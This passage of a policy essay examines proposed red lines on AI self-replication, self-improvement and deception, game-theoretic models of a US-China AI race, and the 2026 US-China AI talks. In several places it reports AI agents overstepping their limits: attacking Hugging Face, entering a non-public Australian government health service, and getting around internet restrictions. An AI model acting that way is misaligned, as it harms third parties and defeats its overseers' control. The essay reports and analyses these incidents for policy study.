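The Beijing statement's rule on replication also prohibits unapproved self-improvement, including building equally or more capable successors, and the Global Call's example is similar. Replication and self-improvement differ greatly in strategic value. Few people have a use for a system that copies itself without permission, but leading laboratories are openly trying to build systems that can do AI research.

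Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made these ratings with its own models, so the exact share is uncertain. OpenAI said the same month that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This kind of work does not necessarily break the rule today, because Claude's human supervisors can approve its contributions and the company still depends on its staff. But the rule concerns what a system is able to do, and automating research is meant to reduce the need for human help. An AI system that could design and train its own successor unaided would violate the Beijing clause even if it always waited for permission. The Global Call's wording would allow such a system if it could not proceed without authorization, though authorization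 would mean little if managers approved research they no longer understood.

Some of the campaign's supporters are working towards this goal, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the Global Call. Signing did not mean endorsing a ban on self-improving systems, because the campaign presents its red lines only as examples and notes that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. His signature shows how easily people can support red lines in general without accepting one that requires them to give up something valuable.

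This clause could put a government at an enormous disadvantage. If automated research speeds up progress, a state that forgoes it may fall behind in every military and commercial use of AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the only plausible way for the United States to keep its technical lead over its adversaries is to go "as quickly as possible." A government that agrees with them will not give up the fastest method of research in exchange for a rule against escaped copies of AI systems.

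Negotiators could put self-improvement in a separate agreement, much as the negotiators of 1972 left limits on spying out of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would give up far less by accepting only the remaining rule on replication, but it would also protect them less. Self-improvement may be the greater danger, even though states are least likely to accept limits on it. A system that helps design its successors could pass on flaws that nobody notices, and faster research leaves less time to test each new model.

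The cost of an agreement depends on which of these behaviours it covers and whether it bans the act or the ability.

| Behaviour | Strategic worth | Cost of forgoing it | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying that nobody approved | Almost none | Low: mainly better security, which laboratories need anyway | Fairly sure |
| Spreading that a state orders | Some, mainly against isolated networks | Low to moderate, and higher if capable models become small | Unsure: the precedents are computer worms, not AI systems |
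| Working while cut off from command | High | High, unless the rule accepts automatic shutdown limits | Fairly sure |
| Deceiving overseers | Almost none, except for fooling foreign inspectors | Low if developers need only monitor for it, high if they must prove it impossible | Fairly sure about the worth, unsure about the proof |
| Deceiving an adversary | High | None directly, since the rule permits it, but some limits on training | Unsure: nobody has published a direct test |
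| Having the skills to replicate | High, because hacking and software engineering use the same skills | High, especially for developers of open-weight models | Fairly sure |
| Improving itself or building its successor | Potentially very high | Potentially very high | Fairly sure that laboratories want it, unsure how much it will speed up progress |

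## When a state would accept the risk to gain an advantage

A government that loses nothing useful by keeping a prohibition has little reason to break it. But if the prohibition slows the country's AI research, the government has to weigh the danger of losing control against the danger of falling behind. Researchers have built formal models of this choice, usually for a race to build AI far more capable than people. In some models, rivals race, and in others they rationally hold back. The results differ mostly because of assumptions about how great the danger of losing control is and whether one state's caution reduces it.

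### A model of racing and refraining

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, defined as AI that far outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if that state fears loss of control enough. The paper is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a moratorium in October 2025.

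Each state chooses once, either to race or to refrain. A state that wins safely gets 1 point.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap between front-runner and laggard | 0 (parity) |
| P | A state's own chance of winning if both make the same choice | 0.5 |
| W | The winner's advantage. Losing safely is worth 1 − W | 1, so a safe loser gets nothing |
| C | The cost of lost control, which falls on both states | Varies |
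| s | The chance that a winner who raced keeps control | 0.85 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | 0.2 |
| B | The speed gained by racing, (1 − s)/σ | 0.75 |

Refraining carries no risk in this model. If the rival refrains, a state does better to refrain too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] (1 − e^(−B)) (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, a state does better to refrain when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] (e^B − 1) (1 − P) − 1

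Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage and with the state's chance of losing (1 − P). A state that is likely to win anyway gains little from extra speed.

In the example, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. Below 0.76, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both refrained. Above 2.16, each refrains even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, each refrains only if it trusts the other to refrain too, as in the assurance game.

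Suppose C is 1, meaning that a state considers losing control as far below defeat as victory is above it. Racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 68%, but if it won, it would have a 15% chance of losing control. Its expected payoff would be 0.475, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get if both states refrained. If its rival raced, it would get 0.275 by racing and 0.219 by refraining. It should therefore refrain only if it thinks the rival is at least 70% likely to refrain. If C is 2, that threshold falls to 6%, so in this range a moderate increase in a state's fear of losing control can greatly reduce how much it needs to trust its rival.

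The next table applies the same formulas to other cases. A state refrains if C is above the number shown.

| Situation | If the rival refrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, as above | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal rivals, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Equal rivals, less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Front-runner, gap of 0.3 | Refrains at any positive C | 0.15 |
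| Laggard, gap of 0.3 | 1.88 | 4.17 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always wins, and σ sets how much luck affects which one, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A lower σ encourages racing because extra speed then wins more reliably.

### How much speed the rule costs

In the paper's model, a state that accepts a 15% chance of disaster always moves faster. But an AI system that copies itself without approval doesn't help its owner's research, so tolerating that danger may gain the owner no speed. Setting B to 0 and keeping s at 0.85 models this case, though it departs from the paper's definition of B. Both thresholds then fall to −1, so each state refrains from racing at any positive C, even if the winner takes everything and even if the rival races, because racing would add a 15% chance of disaster without improving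 the chance of winning.

A small gain in speed does not change this result. If two rivals are equal and W is 1, a state that takes a 15% risk while the other refrains benefits only if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to above about 59%, because 85% of 59% is about 50%.

But a rule that barely slows a state down can still fail if it also removes little risk. Suppose a shortcut raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 52% and carries a 1% chance of losing control if it wins. The state will take the shortcut unless C is above about 2.8. Negotiators therefore have to compare how much a rule slows a state down with how much risk it removes.

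A ban on unapproved copying would probably barely slow AI development, but a ban on AI that improves itself could slow it a great deal. If B were 3 instead of 0.75, equal rivals would refrain together once C passed about 2.2, but neither would refrain alone unless C passed 53. Between those values, fear of losing control could still make mutual restraint worthwhile, but each government would need good evidence that the other was complying.

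### How large the danger is

The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

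These surveys covered the future of AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of the *extra* danger that a state creates by racing. The model also assumes that refraining reduces the danger to zero, but a researcher could fear AI a great deal and still think that a pause would remove only part of the risk.

The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. With the speed gain still at 0.75, a government that estimates the risk of racing at 5% instead of 15% joins an equal rival in refraining only if C is above 4.3. If it estimates the risk at 1%, C must be above 25. A government might well set C that high if it thinks lost control could mean extinction, but not if it expects something like the Hugging Face incident. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still choose differently if they disagree about how likely it is.

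The rest of the model is also very simple. The race has one round and two players, and both states assign the same value to losing control. When both refrain, one still wins safely and loses nothing from delay, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the benefits of superintelligence for everyone. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge many of these simplifications and expect that additional players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also note that a president who faces an election within four years may prefer a choice that is bad for the country in the long run.

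### Why other models reach different conclusions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Roussel and colleagues object that this model never makes a disaster worse than total defeat by a rival. In their own model, with W set to 1, that assumption would mean a C of 0, and equal rivals would race.

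*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents racing as even harder to avoid. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps racing. The paper justifies this by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. But a disaster does not reduce security in this formula, so the prisoner's dilemma follows from how the paper defines security. Its argument applies to governments that care only about their position relative to a rival.

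Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, allow for both outcomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Two equal countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

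(0.5 − x) × (payoff for first place − payoff for second place) > c

Suppose first place is worth 10 points, second place is worth 2, and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 1.6 points. If c is less than 1.6, both countries accelerate. If c is greater, both can keep to the baseline pace, though mutual acceleration is also stable.

In the RAND model, a country never holds back alone, however large c is, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a state will do so if C is high enough. The RAND model assumes that the first country to accelerate brings the full harm on both, so the second adds no danger by accelerating too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a state that holds back still prevents disaster if it wins. RAND's assumption may suit human extinction, which can happen only once. It suits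 AI escapes short of extinction less well, because a country that secures its own laboratories has fewer accidents even if its rival is careless.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They assume that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers, undermine liberal democracy and cause loss of control.

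Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with those who see a prisoner's dilemma is therefore largely about facts. Under RAND's formula, either side could be right, depending on how the shared danger compares with the advantage of coming first. But the decisive advantage Katzke and Futerman assume also makes winning more attractive, so even a large danger may not be large enough to outweigh it. Philip Root's 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more cautious and finds only that adding cumulative existential risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

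### Safer technology and better information

Making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because a state that had held back may deploy it once it becomes less risky. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They expect it to weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

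Roussel and colleagues' formulas produce the same effect. If two equal rivals have C and W both at 1 and racing carries a 15% risk, they can both refrain, and the danger is zero. If better engineering reduces the risk to 5% without reducing the speed gain, each state races whatever the other does, and they face a 5% chance of disaster. This supports pairing safety research with an agreement. It is hardly a reason to stop the research, since two states that were already racing would benefit from the lower risk.

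Safety research is more helpful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress favours restraint because a firm that pauses can continue sooner. But even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can, each may race if it expects the other to.

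Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can lead a state to take more risk or less, depending on what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that a state may give up if it learns it is far behind, but may abandon safety to win if it learns the race is close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities made the paper's simulated races safer than private knowledge did, except where a small lead was very likely to bring victory.

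Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. A firm that breaks a pause can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Evidence that a rival is keeping the rules is therefore useful in an AI agreement, but an exact ranking of the two countries' best models could encourage a close competitor to take more risks.

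### The laggard's incentive

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a gap of 0.3 gives the front-runner an 82% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If C is 1, the front-runner refrains and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 18% to 32%, which is worth the added danger. The front-runner knows this but still refrains, because the added risk of disaster from racing would outweigh its better chance of winning. An agreement between such states would mainly need to give the laggard a reason to hold back.

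Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard cuts corners only if the two states are highly hostile and it is fairly close behind. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, by contrast, a laggard becomes more willing to race the further behind it is. This result is an artefact of assuming that a state loses nothing if it races and fails. At a gap of 1, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7% to only 1.4%, so even a small loss from racing would make the attempt pointless.

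In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people take more risks when they are behind. They matched 338 participants in a repeated race. In each round, a player could choose a safe option and advance 1 step, or an unsafe option and advance 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

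The experiment did not confirm the researchers' hypotheses. Players chose the unsafe option about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. If both had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose the unsafe option, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

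The title therefore overstates the evidence on falling behind. The evidence that players copied each other's recklessness is better and supports the view that trust matters. But the players were not governments, and they risked only their own setbacks rather than a shared disaster.

China is the laggard, with the United States several months ahead. Yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", while Washington has declared its determination to win. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts almost the reverse for two states that fear losing control equally. The two governments may assess the danger or the prize differently, or Washington may not consider its lead secure. If China would hold back, the United States could start a race by assuming that it won't.

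Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither side would gain by breaking the pact. But they find that when the rewards of leading are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the capability gap is neither too small nor too large. The leader would also have to be willing to help a rival catch up in other fields.

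### How long restraint can last

Most of these models assume that states decide once, but in practice each government would reconsider as the technology improved. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until one of them reaches AGI. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant. Suppose that, after subtracting the shared danger, a country gains 1 point by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, the baseline pace needs to earn only 0.11 points more per round than acceleration to keep the country from switching. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 1 point more.

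*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how a pause becomes less stable over time. If the leader stops alone, the laggard takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In Gan's example, the laggard starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. If both countries pause, their computing power keeps growing, so either could secretly resume and advance faster than before. After two years of pausing, the laggard in the example could catch up in less than six months.

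The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring each country needs to deter cheating. In the example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year US-Chinese pause. In this example, a pause that long would require much cheaper monitoring or other measures that make cooperation more valuable.

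Gan's dates depend on invented national payoffs and on a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, but it applies mainly to agreements that hold back valuable capabilities, and a ban on unapproved copying doesn't do that.

### What companies have done

AI developers have already had to choose between safety and speed. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Roussel and colleagues expect states to behave in roughly the same way, holding back when they are well ahead and racing when the contest is close.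 Anthropic's decision also shows that a unilateral promise to hold back can be abandoned when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding results) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more widely after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

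Neither company waited for a rival to promise the same, so fear of further accidents was apparently enough to justify a short delay, though concern about reputation and pressure from officials may also have contributed. But the August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would give up a lasting advantage. That September, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development across the industry, and the heads of several rivals supported him. If the companies had wanted to slow down regardless of what their rivals did, they would have had less need for a common pace.

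Companies are an imperfect guide to states. A developer can lose customers, face lawsuits or have to obey its government. Washington could require all American developers to slow down together, but no authority could impose a pause on both the United States and China. A government may also value a lead more than a company does, because it fears military defeat as well as lost revenue. On the other hand, a government is responsible for a whole population. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

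States have sometimes continued dangerous work after it killed their own citizens. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but it was secretly developing them and continued for more than a decade after the accident. The accident was far too small to threaten the Soviet state, and Soviet leaders evidently considered the weapons worth the risk.

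## What governments have said and agreed about losing control of AI

The case for mutual restraint depends on the American and Chinese governments both fearing the loss of control of AI. Officials from each have said that AI must remain under human control, though not always at the same time. Neither government is known to have accepted a limit on its own AI systems because of that danger.

The United States and China first warned jointly about AI in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. They signed a declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, that serious harm could come from people misusing AI or from developers failing to control it. The declaration did not call for any restrictions. Later that month President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious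 about setting up an emergency channel for AI, and they authorised talks.

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear accord

The talks between the United States and China opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

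The suspicion had some basis. A country that proposes limits to a rival behind it may just want to stay ahead, and the United States had been restricting China's supply of chips since 2022. The newspaper's named sources are all American, so the Chinese delegates might describe the meeting differently. But China's public summary at the time protested against American restrictions, which fits the American account.

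In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording still allows a military to use AI to detect missile launches or advise the people who decide, so it is much narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly because it showed that the two governments could agree on anything to do with AI. Neither government gave up much, since neither had shown any wish to let AI decide to use nuclear weapons.

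Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That September, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

### China's own statements

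Chinese officials had talked about losing control of AI before they met the Americans in Geneva. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments. (Russia's representative doubted that anyone knew enough about the risks to call AI a threat to international stability.) That October, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI always to remain under human control. It also condemned technological monopolies and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, so China linked safety to its complaint about chips from the start.

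The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published four months after Geneva, in September 2024, contained the most explicit official description of the danger. It warned that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, not law, so it doesn't show that the Chinese government would make a laboratory give anything up. But it suggests that the government doesn't consider the danger imaginary. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, and he may have had little interest in a subject that other parts of the government took more seriously.

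Sullivan gave another explanation to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the Chinese are less preoccupied than the Americans with artificial general intelligence and so found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". Chinese companies have concentrated on using AI in factories, robots and other products. If he is right, Beijing may regard loss of control as a real but mainly American danger, because American companies are the ones trying to build the systems most likely to escape.

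Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China fell behind by choice. Chinese researchers follow American work closely, and several heads of leading laboratories have complained that they lack computing power. The newspaper suggests that Beijing could use its weaker position to win concessions in talks. It adds that Washington now believes earlier agreements, such as the one admitting China to the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage.

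Chinese experts who advise the government do not all agree on AI risk. Xue Lan, who has chaired a state committee of experts on AI governance, signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which set red lines on replication and deception. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears about AI are no reason to obstruct it. SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, adds that Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals. That restriction is close to a loss-of-control red line, so an adviser with his views could reject a general slowdown and still support a narrow prohibition.

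### What changed in 2026

The US government became interested again in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company did not release it to the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

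The alarm was mostly about what people could do with such a model, and much less about the model escaping. Fear of a rival's cyberattacks gives governments as much reason to impose export controls as to set up a hotline. The Chinese reaction also seems to have included distress at being left behind. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at the Beijing summit to start new talks on AI safety. The former American officials in the article argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may have been well suited to persuading sceptics in Washington, but it would hardly reassure Chinese officials who already suspected a trap. Beijing said little in public.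 On 24 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI (新京报, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026).

By then AI systems had begun to cause incidents without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model had also entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

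Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what would happen if AI agents instead got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The two countries share an interest here, because neither would want to retaliate for an accident.

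### The September agreement

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposal as a line of communication, not anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Chinese officials did not say at the time whether they accepted the proposal.

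China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials responsible for AI safety therefore also negotiate tariffs, unlike the naval officers who ran the annual reviews after 1972. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). A trade dispute could easily delay talks about AI escaping human control.

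Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their Washington summit later in September. They agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's more careful answer that China respected the American wording. Chinese officials continued to say "artificial intelligence".

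The disagreement is partly about Trump's choice of words, but it could matter if the two governments ever draft rules. A rule that covered only superintelligence, as researchers normally define it, would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The two governments' accounts differ in other ways too. The table also includes what they said in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
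|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Managing shared risks, preventing misunderstandings, comparing ways to test models before release | Exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Either side promptly warns the other of a serious incident involving its models | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
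| Human control | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomous "major military actions" | AI must remain under human control, with no specific limit on military systems |

China and the United States also disagree about where the rules should come from. On 28 September a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China valued the UN's central role in governing AI and was ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Five days earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Security Council on the dangers, the Associated Press reported. But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. For now, a bilateral agreement is the only kind that both governments seem willing to discuss.

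### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting both sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they were establishing the warning channel, so it was apparently not yet working.

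At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences, according to the broadcaster Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The report does not mention him discussing testing or warnings. A week later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what incidents it would cover or what either government should do after a warning.

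Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). His 2023 initiative used nearly the same wording. Trump proposed expanding cooperation in farm products, energy and AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*. He apparently talked about AI as business rather than as a danger, although he was more cautious in public.

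The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Nor had anyone explained what would count as human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

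Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, their agreement would limit only how armies use AI. It would not stop a laboratory from building a system that copies itself or deceives its engineers, so a government could keep a human in charge of every missile and still lose control of a research model.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them. A day earlier he had told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

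The leaders' meeting was separate from the working dialogue they had promised for November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue and were preparing the agenda and list of participants within the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and no results were public by 4 December.

Some people outside government already want the dialogue to go further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from warnings after an accident to obligations that might prevent one, and each government would have to impose them on its own companies.

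### The rivalry over the same technology

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the AI dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the November press conference where he promised guardrails, he also said, "But whoever wins SI wins," according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). In the models of an AI race, a government that believes this values winning almost as highly as the model allows, so it will accept more danger to win.

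Bessent sees no contradiction between competing and agreeing on safety. In the CNBC interview he said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about that rule. But he also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was probably not counting the accidental break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models earlier that year.

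If American officials think the danger comes from Chinese models, and Chinese officials think it comes from the American race for general intelligence, those beliefs give each government a reason to want the other to stop, but no reason to stop itself. Both could sincerely make the same statement about human control and still want opposite rules.

The United States has also continued to restrict Chinese access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls are coercive because they limit what a rival can do whether or not it agrees. They may also make the United States more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings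 Institution told the newspaper that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the discussions. By the same reasoning, Trump might no longer be willing to talk if a Chinese model caught up.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more sceptical. He thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire still sees some use in talks, which could build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Chan expects no grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future.

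American politics has become somewhat more favourable to cooperation with China on AI. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Six months later, the president announced joint guardrails. By then, technology outages at home had led him to replace his cyber director, and voters had shown opposition to new data centres. He may have wanted a popular announcement more than a binding rule, but a few months earlier few people would have expected him to think guardrails would be popular.

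### How much the promises cost

So far, none of these promises requires a sacrifice that could reassure a rival. A government that planned to cheat would still say that AI must remain under human control, because saying so requires it to give up nothing. The nuclear accord and the reported understanding on military decisions rule out things that neither side had said it wanted to do. The United States has kept its export controls, and neither government has published any limit on its laboratories that it accepted as part of these talks.

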